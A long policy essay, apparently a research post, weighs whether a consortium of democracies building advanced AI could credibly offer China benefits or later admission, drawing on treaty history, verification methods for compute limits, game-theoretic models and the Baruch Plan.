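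The gap is some reason to expect the likely founders to stay democratic. But people were judging how to govern their own country, and they may want something different for superintelligence. Someone who likes the idea of a strong leader may also value elections. It is also worrying that 31% of the public in the countries holding power is open to authoritarian rule.

The survey also has little bearing on China's place in the project. It might be an argument against a worldwide vote, but China would take part through its government, which is already authoritarian regardless of its citizens' views.

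The prospect of world government makes democratic control more important to the founders, but it also gives outsiders more reason to resist. Forethought expects this prospect to make outsiders more likely to steal model weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres. This is partly why Forethought would offer them benefits and guarantees, though it would still give authoritarian states little formal power.

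### Starting small and growing

Many international organisations start with a few members and add others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that this can produce much deeper cooperation than inviting everyone at once. Founders who want strict rules can write them first and then admit candidates in order of how much cooperation each wants. They tested the idea on the history of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements.

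A simplified version of their model has eleven countries that share a sea and vote on how much each may pollute it. The country with the middle preference decides the result. If all eleven join, the sixth-strictest country gets the limit it wants. If only the five strictest join, the third-strictest does. If those five then admit the sixth and seventh countries straight away, the limit loosens to the one the fourth prefers. If they wait until the sixth and seventh both prefer the third country's limit, they can admit them without loosening it.

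Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objects that this conflict between size and strictness comes from assuming that every member must follow the same rule. Many treaties set different obligations for different members. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, countries did not all have to cut their emissions to the same level. GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, admitted India early on, although India was among the most protectionist countries in the world. Where rules can differ, excluding a country only loses whatever cooperation it would have offered.

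The trade agreement may not be a good example for Gilligan. Bearce and Eldredge found that both GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade most when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, the effect shrank and eventually became statistically insignificant. But later members differed from the first ones in many ways, so size may not be the whole explanation.

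A frontier laboratory fits the model of Downs and colleagues better than Gilligan's. Members could contribute different amounts and receive different benefits, but a limit on outside training must be the same for all, because a member with a looser limit could overtake the project. The laboratory also needs a single security standard. If China wanted weaker rules and had the votes to get them, those rules would apply to every member.

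The fear that China would weaken the rules is a weak reason to exclude it from a project with fixed voting shares. Under Forethought's plan, China couldn't block a decision by itself. If it joined later and bought all the equity on sale to later members, the nine founders would still have just enough votes for a two-thirds majority without it. If it joined as a tenth founder, seven of the ten founders would be enough to pass a decision.

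Gradual admission also takes time. Spain and Portugal became democracies in the 1970s and joined the European Community in 1986, but an intelligence explosion could be over within a year. Gradual admission works only while the founders gain from new members. Countries around a polluted sea want their neighbours to join a cleanup agreement because each new member makes the water cleaner. Founders who could enforce a worldwide limit on AI alone would no longer need others' cooperation, and the theory gives no reason to expect them to keep admitting members.

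### Joining because the alternative is worse

A country may join an organisation voluntarily and still wish that nobody had created it. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber attributed this to "go-it-alone power". If a group of countries would gain from a new arrangement even without anyone else, they can create it, and the others can no longer keep the old situation. The others must then choose between joining on terms they dislike and suffering the disadvantages of exclusion. *Globalization and Political Conflict* (Gruber, 2001) applies the idea to open markets, which a government may join even though it would rather return to a world where every country protected its own market.

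As an invented example, suppose China's present position is worth 50 points to it. Once the consortium goes ahead, staying out is worth 20 and joining is worth 30. China would be right to join, but it would still be 20 points worse off than if there had been no consortium, so its joining would not show that the terms were fair.

Decisive power would let the founders offer China an even worse deal. If the value to China of staying out fell to 5, they could offer it 6 and still expect it to accept. America's allies have the same problem, though a milder one, because Washington can go ahead without them.

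In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praises Gruber's account of why states join such institutions when the balance of power suggests they shouldn't, but disputes his explanation for why states have become less inclined to form counterweights to strong powers. The dispute matters here because Gruber's losers either join or stay out, whereas China could build a counterweight. It could fund a rival project, gather a bloc around it or try to sabotage the founders' work. These options become more attractive as staying out becomes less worthwhile, so an overwhelming lead by the founders could push China towards joining or towards one of these much more dangerous responses.

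Penalties can also persuade countries to join. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) lists four conditions for a successful club: the members have something to share, each gains from belonging, none wants to leave, and the club can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost. Nordhaus proposes a club whose members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on all imports from non-members.

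He simulated the decisions of 15 regions at four carbon prices and 11 tariff levels. With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, joining a club without penalties would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year compared with staying out, while a 4% tariff would turn that into a gain of $44.1 billion. But at $100 a ton, not every region joined even with a 10% tariff, because cutting emissions was so expensive that most countries preferred the penalty unless the tariff was very high.

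Giving up frontier AI is probably more like the $100 price than the $25 one, so a modest penalty would not persuade a major power to do it. The founders have already used part of the severe penalty by restricting chip sales to China, so they can offer to lift those restrictions but can't threaten to impose them.

In about 12% of the cases in Nordhaus's simulations, a region ended up worse off than with no cooperation, usually because its economy was carbon-intensive. This is another example of Gruber's point that a club can benefit the world as a whole and still harm some countries whether they join or not.

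Another problem with the climate comparison is that a ban on frontier training may achieve very little if one capable country ignores it. A climate club is useful even if a few countries stay out, because every ton of avoided emissions does some good. Nordhaus notes that his model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which would raise a different set of problems. Countries outside the club in his model also have nothing to fear beyond a tariff. If China expected the consortium to gain decisive power, it would weigh the loss of trade against the loss of its independence.

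### The case for dealing with China first

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) argues that any race to AGI between the United States and China is "not an arms race but a suicide race". An arms race leaves the winner ahead, but if developers build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, both sides lose. Tegmark thinks this is likely, and that a Western bid for the lead would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, with both sides cutting corners on safety.

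Supporters of a consortium can reply that a lead provides time to solve the control problem. The disagreement is partly about how much time that would take. Forethought thinks pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Tegmark is prepared to wait another couple of decades for AGI.

Tegmark would develop "tool AI" as quickly as possible, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own protection, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies would have to quantify the risk. A jet engine, for example, must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing in any hour. AGI could not meet such a standard today, so nobody could legally develop it until someone learned to control it. The United States and China would later harmonise their rules and press other countries to adopt them.

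This plan requires little trust at the start, because each government would restrain its own companies for its own reasons. One commenter on the essay pointed out, however, that a controllable assistant could help somebody build an uncontrollable AI. Tegmark replied that the standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted assistants. Another commenter suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than loss of control. Tegmark answered that even someone who believed this would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it.

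The hardest question came from a reader who asked what the United States should do if China refused to cooperate and pushed for AGI as fast as possible. The reader saw only two options, racing or hoping that China would change its mind.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a more demanding form of cooperation, in which countries would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the halt to a wartime alliance between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Here the United States and China would probably lead, and the common enemy would be uncontrolled superintelligence.

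MIRI does not think deterrence would be enough, because the promise of unlimited wealth and power might tempt some states and companies to defy any threat. Members would therefore have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. They would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, monitor the production and use of compute, and combine rewards with the threat of enforcement. Unlike the consortium's founders, they would accept the same ban as everyone else.

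MIRI's wartime examples also show that rivals tend to unite late. The Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany until German troops invaded in June 1941. The alliance between China's Nationalists and Communists was uneasy throughout, and their civil war resumed once Japan was defeated. MIRI concedes that people may not see superintelligence as a clear or external threat, and hopes the danger will become obvious in time for governments to act. But if it becomes obvious only when an AI is already out of control, governments might not have time to act.

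Verification is a problem for both a halt and the consortium, whose founders could reward a country for staying out of frontier training only if they could check that it had. But if the checks failed, a secret Chinese project would start behind a consortium that was still advancing, whereas under a halt it could overtake everyone.

A halt is in some ways easier to negotiate than a joint laboratory with China, since neither side would have to show the other its model weights. The two governments already discuss AI, so they could begin without a new institution. But both would have to give up something they believe is vital to their security and economic growth, and neither has shown any sign of doing so.

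Trust depends on what each government believes about the technology. Aschenbrenner objected to an early deal because both sides would be tempted to cheat if a lead of a few months could be decisive. The temptation disappears if both expect that the winner would lose control too, but a government that still expects to control what it builds will want to win. Even in the scenario MIRI considers plausible, only one of the two governments is fairly confident of disaster, while the other has just enough doubt to hesitate.

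Approaching China first is easier to reverse than starting with the allies. If talks with China failed, the allies could still form a consortium, although they would have lost time. If they announced the consortium first, Beijing would have good reason to see any later offer of a halt as an attempt to protect their lead. That favours starting with China, unless AGI is so close that the founders don't have time for the talks.

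### Other ways to build AGI

Forethought prefers a consortium to the alternatives, but worries that one would be very unusual, could make poor decisions, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. It also expects that if a private company came close to AGI, the company's government would step in anyway and hastily set up a project without allies.

The table compares the main routes, including open global investment, in which companies build AGI and people and governments anywhere can buy shares in them.

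| Route | Abuse of power | Loss of control over the AI | A rival's likely response | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of democracies | Members restrain each other, but may end up governing the world | A lead allows pauses, though bureaucracy could waste it | Race, unless the terms for outsiders are good | American consent, and keeping secrets among nine states |
| US government alone | High, because nobody outside the country can restrain it | Quicker decisions, but perhaps a smaller lead | Race, with less hope of sharing the benefits | Little legitimacy abroad |
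| Regulated private companies | Lower while several companies compete | Competition encourages haste | Race, much as now | The government may take over the winner |
| UN-led project | Many states share control, including autocracies | Less racing if the main powers join | Join, if the terms suit it | American refusal and Security Council vetoes |
| Open global investment | Shareholders share control, but the host government can overrule them | Depends on regulation and the number of companies | Buy shares and keep building its own AI | Trust in the host government |
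| US-Chinese halt | Low while the halt lasts | Low if everyone complies | Join, but perhaps cheat | Verification, and convincing both governments of the danger |

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed open global investment in AI companies. The host government would regulate the companies' safety but promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Bostrom thinks well-established property law may prove more reliable than an institution governments create specially for AGI.

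Bostrom also argues that it would spread ownership more evenly than a national project. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is extremely unequal. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

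Bostrom doesn't expect China to abandon its own AI projects if it can buy shares, though they might become less urgent. Shareholders would have votes and profits, but the host government could still restrict what the companies sold abroad. If a foreign government had owned a fifth of Anthropic in June 2026, its citizens would still have lost access to Fable.

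## What would outsiders be offered, and how could a rival qualify for entry?

Under Forethought's plan, a non-member country in good standing would be about as dependent as a foreign shareholder in an American AI company. The members would choose which models the country could use, and could vote to end the arrangement.

### The offer

Forethought would offer outsiders paid access to some models, trade in AI products, a fraction of the profits, a promise to respect their sovereignty, and "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". Customers would use the models through an API, which lets them run a model without holding its weights. The draft treaty doesn't define the newly valuable resources. Forethought suggests elsewhere that a superintelligent project might seize resources in space, so a share of them could end up worth more than the other four offers.

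| Benefit | Poor state | Middle power | Nuclear power with its own AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to some models | Useful once people have electricity, devices and internet | Useful for companies and public services | Worth little, since its own models do much of the same work |
| Trade in AI products | Cheaper software and medicines | Probably the largest item, since exclusion could hit most of its exports | Valuable, though a large home market softens exclusion |
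| Share of profits | Could be a noticeable part of national income | Modest | Tiny beside its economy |
| Promise to respect sovereignty | Welcome, but it could not enforce it | Welcome, especially without a strong ally | The most valuable item, if it could trust it |

A poor state would give up almost nothing by accepting the offer, because it could never have afforded a frontier training run. It might not gain much from access to AI either. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reports that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet, and that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Cash would help more, since a government can spend it on power lines or clinics, but rich countries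 have a poor record of paying. Only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target in 2023.

Most countries already have two of the five benefits. They trade in AI products, and international law forbids others to violate their sovereignty. The consortium would mostly be offering not to take these away, which fits Gruber's point about countries joining because the alternative has become worse.

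A nuclear power has more to lose, because its own weapons currently protect it. In Forethought's most extreme scenario, the project could disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and the nuclear power would then depend on a promise from its rivals for its safety.

### What the profits would be worth

Forethought reserves 5% of the equity to split equally among countries and another 5% to split by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get 0.85% from the population split and 0.03% from the equal split among roughly 195 countries. It would receive about 0.9% of the profits in total in return for giving up frontier training.

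The table uses round figures of $20 trillion for China's economy, 1.4 billion for its population and 340 million for the population of the United States. The United States would hold 52% of the equity.

| Project's annual profit | China's share | Relative to China's economy today | Per person in China | Per person in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.04% | $6 | $1,500 |
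| $10 trillion | $88 billion | 0.4% | $63 | $15,000 |
| $100 trillion | $876 billion | 4.4% | $630 | $153,000 |

Americans would have paid for their equity and China would have paid nothing, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable. But the project would have to earn almost as much as the world economy now produces before China's share reached 5% of China's current GDP. No government is likely to abandon a strategic industry for the sums in the first two rows.

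The same formula is generous for a small, poor country. A country with ten million people and an average income of $1,000 would receive about $32 a head, or 3% of its national income, at a profit of $1 trillion. At $10 trillion, it would receive nearly a third of its national income.

Profits of $100 trillion are conceivable if an intelligence explosion happens. Forethought takes seriously a world in which the economy doubles every year, which would make it 32 times its present size after five years. But larger profits would not change the ratio between the shares, so the United States would still get about 59 times as much as China, and money and AI would quickly turn into military strength. The payment would become attractive to China only once the gap in power had become frightening, so China would probably care more about its relative position than its income.

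Raising the percentage would help only up to a point. To pay China the equivalent of a tenth of its present economy out of a $10 trillion profit, the founders would have to give it 20% of the equity, more than America's eight founding allies would hold combined. China could also get a stake of that size by joining as a member, but it would have to buy it.

### Benefits that a state can keep after leaving

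The benefits have to be generous enough to attract countries, but O'Keefe worries that they might leave and keep what they were given.

Chips and model weights are hard to take back. Once a data centre is built in a country, its government can expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Dennis and colleagues also cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology makes a race more intense, because it gives a lagging state new hope of winning.

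With API access, by contrast, the supplier can cut a country off in an afternoon, as the June order showed. A country that relies on a foreign model to run its hospitals and tax offices would therefore struggle to refuse the supplier's demands. Dennis and colleagues list this kind of coercion among the main dangers of benefit-sharing.

Forethought proposes giving non-members benefits that members can switch off. But its draft treaty would let full members buy frontier chips, which are about the easiest benefit to keep after leaving. If China joined, bought two million H100-equivalents (roughly doubling its present stock), and then left, the new chips alone could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks at 40% of their rated speed.

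One compromise is to sell outsiders chips that need a renewable licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. No chip with such secure controls exists yet, and many states would refuse to give a foreign power that control. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone used the controls might make them more acceptable, but nobody has worked out the details.

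The founders could also share things that are useful to have but do little to help a rival laboratory, such as cash, medical software and tools for defending computer networks. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China, a rival, because a collision in orbit would harm both. Outsiders could still use the cash to buy chips on the black market, though more slowly than through an open sale.

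### The nuclear bargain

O'Keefe's plan is named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Under Eisenhower's proposal, the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy, and an international agency would check that they used it peacefully. That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), began work in 1957.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned the idea into a formal exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and opened their nuclear sites to inspectors. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed other members to helping them develop it. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

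India's case shows the risk of offering a benefit that the recipient can keep. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. India, which never joined the treaty, used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. The main exporting countries tightened their export controls in response, and developing countries that had kept their promises complained that they were losing technology the treaty had offered them.

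O'Keefe acknowledges that many in the Global South think programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short of their aims. They are also disappointed with progress on disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power has joined it.

Yet almost every country has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its disappointing benefits, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. Most members did not much want a bomb as long as their neighbours had none, and many had American protection. Middle powers might accept limits on AI for similar reasons.

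The precedent is much less encouraging for a rival already near the frontier. The treaty recognised any state that had tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear power. China, which had tested one in 1964, kept its arsenal when it joined in 1992. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. India gained access to civilian nuclear trade in 2008 without joining the treaty or disarming. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the best terms go to countries that build the technology first and negotiate later.

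### What an applicant would have to prove

Good standing requires a country to stay below the training limit and not attack members. A strict reading of the second condition would probably exclude China from the start, because the draft counts cyberattacks as attacks and Western governments have accused Chinese state hackers of many. The draft provides no way to regain good standing after a violation, and it does not similarly ban members from ordinary hacking. At first, the United States would have enough votes to decide alone who qualified.

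The table shows how inspectors might check an applicant's claims. The last row applies only to members that want permission to train a larger model.

| What the applicant must show | Checks that work now | Checks still in development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has declared every large data centre | Satellite images, power records, spies and whistleblowers | Better ways to find small sites | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
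| It has declared all its chips | Sales and customs records, and counts on site | A worldwide chip registry and secure location checks | Smuggled chips, and chips from its own factories |
| Its chips do only permitted work | Resident inspectors, power monitoring and usage records | Meters inside chips, and cryptographic proof of what a chip trained | An operator can disguise training as other work |
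| Its large models cannot automate AI research | Tests on the finished model | Tests that keep the model confidential | Developers could improve the model after the test |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than trying to detect rogue data centres. Manufacturers' records are a starting point. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for.

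Declaring its chips would be unusually awkward for China, because smugglers may have supplied about a third of its compute. China would have to admit to the smuggling, so the founders would probably have to offer an amnesty. Huawei's chips would be harder to count than Nvidia's, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

Companies have begun to check where chips are. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on 1 December 2026 it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products for American audits. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require location checks on exported chips. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who sponsored it says Nvidia privately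 told him it could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill treats on-site audits as one option among several and describes them as "periodic". An operator who knows the date can move chips out before the auditors arrive, so audits need to be random or at very short notice. China would want a neutral body to hold the chips' location data, since a map of its data centres would help anyone planning to bomb them.

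**Finding hidden sites.** Satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. That figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state hides its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

How much this matters depends on the training limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need nine or ten months to reach the present limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and one of 10,000 would need about eight years, so most sites that satellites would miss are too small to break it. If better algorithms forced the organisation to lower the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 10,000 could break it in a month.

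Detecting secret training could become hopeless during an intelligence explosion. If algorithms became 100,000 times more efficient, as Forethought imagines, 100 H100s could match a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about three days. They would fit in a shipping container, with cooling units like those on an ordinary shop. A cheater would still need the better algorithms, but it could steal them or develop them in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that monitoring declared chips cannot prevent algorithmic progress in secret data centres.

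The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would place continuous monitoring inside declared data centres and have inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. Inspectors could do some of this now, but only by closely examining code and models that the owner wants to keep secret.

Less intrusive methods are improving. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and trained a program to recognise permitted work. The program caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although inspectors could look for simultaneous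 alarms on many chips, because a large training run uses thousands together. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording permitted work as a baseline, the monitor may miss later training and give no sign of failure.

Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. Meters built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. On that schedule, they would appear in new chips between late 2027 and 2030 at the earliest, and in most of the world's chips in the early to mid-2030s.

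The simplest fallback is to turn the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that this would also end the economic benefits of running existing models, which would make restraint far more expensive.

Checks that rely on people may be easier to use than those that rely on hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, and describes whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work as the most readily available. A frontier project employs many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. But a government could keep them quiet by punishing leakers severely, and a small secret project would involve fewer people.

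For now, founders could check a 10²⁷ limit with some confidence if China admitted inspectors to its data centres and chip factories. They do not yet have checks that are both reliable and as discreet as a government guarding military secrets would want.

### Letting a rival in without handing over the models

Even an applicant that passed every inspection could join in order to steal. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, supports a joint project by the United States and its allies but thinks that admitting an adversary would create "an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft". The new member's engineers could copy files or learn training methods, and its officials would see plans that helped hackers choose targets. When Belfield wrote, in 2024, no AI company's security could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone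 a capable state.

Tighter vetting would help, but some secure government sites accept only citizens and exclude people with close family in hostile countries. Under such rules, few engineers from China could work in the laboratory. Forethought's plan would also split the encrypted weights only among the founders, so a later member would get votes and a share of the profits but no part of the key.

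Outsiders could instead get access in stages, starting with safety findings and defensive tools. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* similarly recommends speeding up helpful capabilities while restricting dangerous ones. API access could follow, with usage limits and customer checks. This would protect the weights, although a determined customer could still train an imitation on the model's answers.

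Belfield suggests that the project could later send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, under monitoring to prevent copying and dangerous modifications. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to power stations. The comparison is weaker for a rival, because reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, but stolen weights are ready to use. China's government could seize a licensed company's computers in a day, so the founders would probably offer China only API access.

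Belfield's model for unequal access is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies contribute money and parts but the United States keeps first access to the most advanced capabilities. Turkey was a partner, and its factories made hundreds of parts for the aircraft. In 2019 it took delivery of a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared the system would help Russia learn the F-35's secrets, and the United States expelled Turkey from the programme. Turkey says it had already paid $1.4 billion, and it has never received the aircraft.

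## Could a rival believe that it will be admitted later?

Turkey was a full partner in the F-35 programme when the United States expelled it. China would be in a weaker position, because it would have only the founders' promise to admit it once they are ahead.

The founders give up little today by promising to admit rivals later, because the votes and profits they would share don't exist yet. The offer might also persuade China to hold back. But once the consortium leads, keeping the promise means giving a rival something immensely valuable when the rival can no longer do much about a refusal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Beijing can see it in advance. Even sincere founders may fail to convince anyone, because later leaders with different incentives will make the decision.

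Forethought wants outsiders to receive credible reassurances about their sovereignty, but doesn't explain what would make them credible.

### A small game

An invented example shows how much trust the offer requires. Suppose the total benefit of advanced AI is 1. The outsider first chooses whether to race or wait. If it races, it gets 0.1 and the founders get 0.7, while accidents, sabotage and duplicated work destroy the other 0.2. If it waits, the founders later decide whether to admit it. If they do, the outsider gets 0.2 and the founders get 0.8. If they don't, the founders get the full 1.

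The founders and the outsider are both better off if the outsider waits and is admitted than if they race. But once the outsider has waited, the founders gain 0.2 by excluding it. An outsider that expects this will race, which leaves both sides worse off than if the founders had been able to commit to admitting it.

If the outsider thinks the founders will keep their promise with probability p, waiting is worth 0.2p to it on average. Racing is worth 0.1, so waiting is better only if p is above one half.

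Benefits for countries in good standing would lower this requirement. If an excluded country still received 0.05, it would wait as long as p was above one third. But the founders could later withdraw those benefits, so the country would also have to trust them not to do that.

The value of p depends on how much breaking the promise would harm the founders. An excluded rival could retaliate by stealing model weights or attacking data centres, though it could do less damage as the founders' lead grew. The founders would also suffer political harm, such as a damaged reputation and angry allies. The rival can't know how much future leaders will care about that, so suppose it thinks any amount of political harm between 0 and 0.2 is equally likely. The founders keep their promise if the damage from retaliation and the political harm add up to at least 0.2, which is what they would gain by breaking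 it.

| Founders' lead when they decide | Damage an excluded rival could do | Political price needed to keep them honest | Chance that they admit the outsider | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0 | 100% | 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% | 0.15 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Very large | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% | 0.05 |
| Decisive | 0 | 0.20 | 0% | 0 |

The outsider has to choose before it knows how big the lead will be, so it decides based on the lead it expects. If it expects a very large one, it races, or perhaps attacks while it still can. This is a problem for the consortium plan, because its main purpose is to create a large lead.

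The founders could make up for the outsider's shrinking power to retaliate by agreeing in advance to forfeit something if they broke the promise. In this example, the outsider will wait if the forfeit and the damage it could do add up to more than a tenth of the AI's value. If the founders had a decisive lead, the outsider could do almost no damage, so the forfeit alone would have to exceed a tenth, and it would have to be a fifth to make admission certain. If the AI was worth $50 trillion, the founders would need to put over $5 trillion somewhere they couldn't get it back.

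The example assumes that the founders lose exactly what the newcomer gains. If China's membership brought the founders something, such as its engineers or its help against dangerous AI projects elsewhere, they would lose less by admitting it, and a smaller forfeit would be enough.

### What might bind the founders

Publishing the entry criteria is the easiest option, and Forethought's draft treaty already does it. But under Forethought's voting rules, the founders together have just enough votes to exclude an applicant or to amend the treaty. They could reject China under the existing criteria, or change the criteria and then reject it. At first, the United States could do either alone.

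Counting every unsold share as a vote for admission would be a small change to the treaty, but it would make the criteria much stronger. The founders would then need almost all of their own votes to exclude anyone, so a single founder with an average holding could block an exclusion by withholding its vote. The treaty would have to protect this rule from amendment in the same way, or the founders could repeal it first.

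Even so, somebody has to judge whether an applicant meets the criteria. The European Union published its general conditions for membership in 1993 and opened talks with Turkey in 2005. Turkey is still not a member, partly because it has become less democratic and partly because every member has a veto and several governments never wanted it to join.

A neutral trustee could hold some of the equity for China until it met the conditions for joining. Otherwise, friendly governments might buy all the shares on sale before China applied. But the data centres and models that gave the shares their value would still be on the founders' territory. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so China would have reason to doubt that its shares were safe.

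The founders could also set a date for renegotiating the terms, as Forethought's draft does. The draft borrows this idea from Intelsat, which replaced its temporary terms of 1964 with permanent ones in 1973, when the United States gave up its majority of the votes. But the United States needed other countries to build ground stations and use the network. A consortium with superintelligence would need other countries less and less, and Forethought's deadline could fall as late as five years after AGI, when outsiders would have the least bargaining power. An earlier deadline would help more, but the founders would still have the machines even if their legal authority expired.

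Physical safeguards depend less on the founders' goodwill. Forethought reserves its safeguards for founding members, which protects the allies from Washington but does nothing for China. The founders could instead put some of the compute in a neutral country, or give China a piece of the key so that nobody could unlock new models without China's piece. The founders would find it very hard to share the key, because China could use its piece to stop the whole project.

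Placing chips or weights in China has a different problem, which is that China would be tempted to keep them and leave. A good hostage is something its owner would hate to lose but its holder has little use for, and chips and weights are useful to whoever has them.

Some allies might want China to join. Dutch and South Korean companies would welcome more sales there. If China bought a large stake, the smaller founders would also gain influence, because Washington would more often need their votes to override China. If the final treaty kept the six-of-nine rule, four of them could block China's exclusion, but they would be defying the United States, which protects them, to help its main rival.

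Pax Silica gives a rival little reason to expect admission, since it has grown quickly without admitting one. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's Science and Technology Daily, accused the declaration's signatories of building "an exclusive small circle".

The founders could also admit China before their lead became decisive. They could do it in steps, offering a seat, some votes and access to chips in return for successive limits on China's own training. Neither side would then have to risk much at once. But an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one within a year, when the last and most valuable steps would still be only promises. Early entry would also give China more time to steal the founders' technology, and they would have to trust it not to leave with what it had learned. Still, early entry would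 probably do more than the other measures to convince China, because it depends least on what the founders want after they have won.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to put atomic energy under international control. President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the offer to a United Nations commission on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces the talks.

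Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would own or control every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the authority was in place, countries would stop making bombs, destroy the ones they had and share what they knew with it. The change would happen in stages, but neither Baruch nor later American papers specified the stage at which the United States would give up its bombs.

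According to an IAEA account, the Americans would have handed over know-how first, then plants and nuclear materials, and finally weapons laboratories and finished bombs. Meanwhile, the authority would have started by surveying the world's uranium, so foreign staff would have entered the Soviet Union early.

Baruch also insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto in the Security Council, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. The officials and scientists who had prepared the original plan unanimously opposed the idea because they thought it unworkable. Baruch replied that the plan might give as little as three months' warning of a bomb, which left no time for long debates. Yet the United States had itself wanted a veto when governments negotiated the UN Charter, because it would not let others order American forces into action.

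Truman wrote to Baruch in July that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world couldn't arm against it. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, warned that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union with the stronger military. Dean Acheson, who was in charge of preparing American policy, wanted the early stages to show whether other countries would act in good faith.

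The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counterproposal on 19 June that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and pass laws to punish violations. Committees would work out how to share scientific information and check compliance. Gromyko refused to give up the veto, and in July he rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts.

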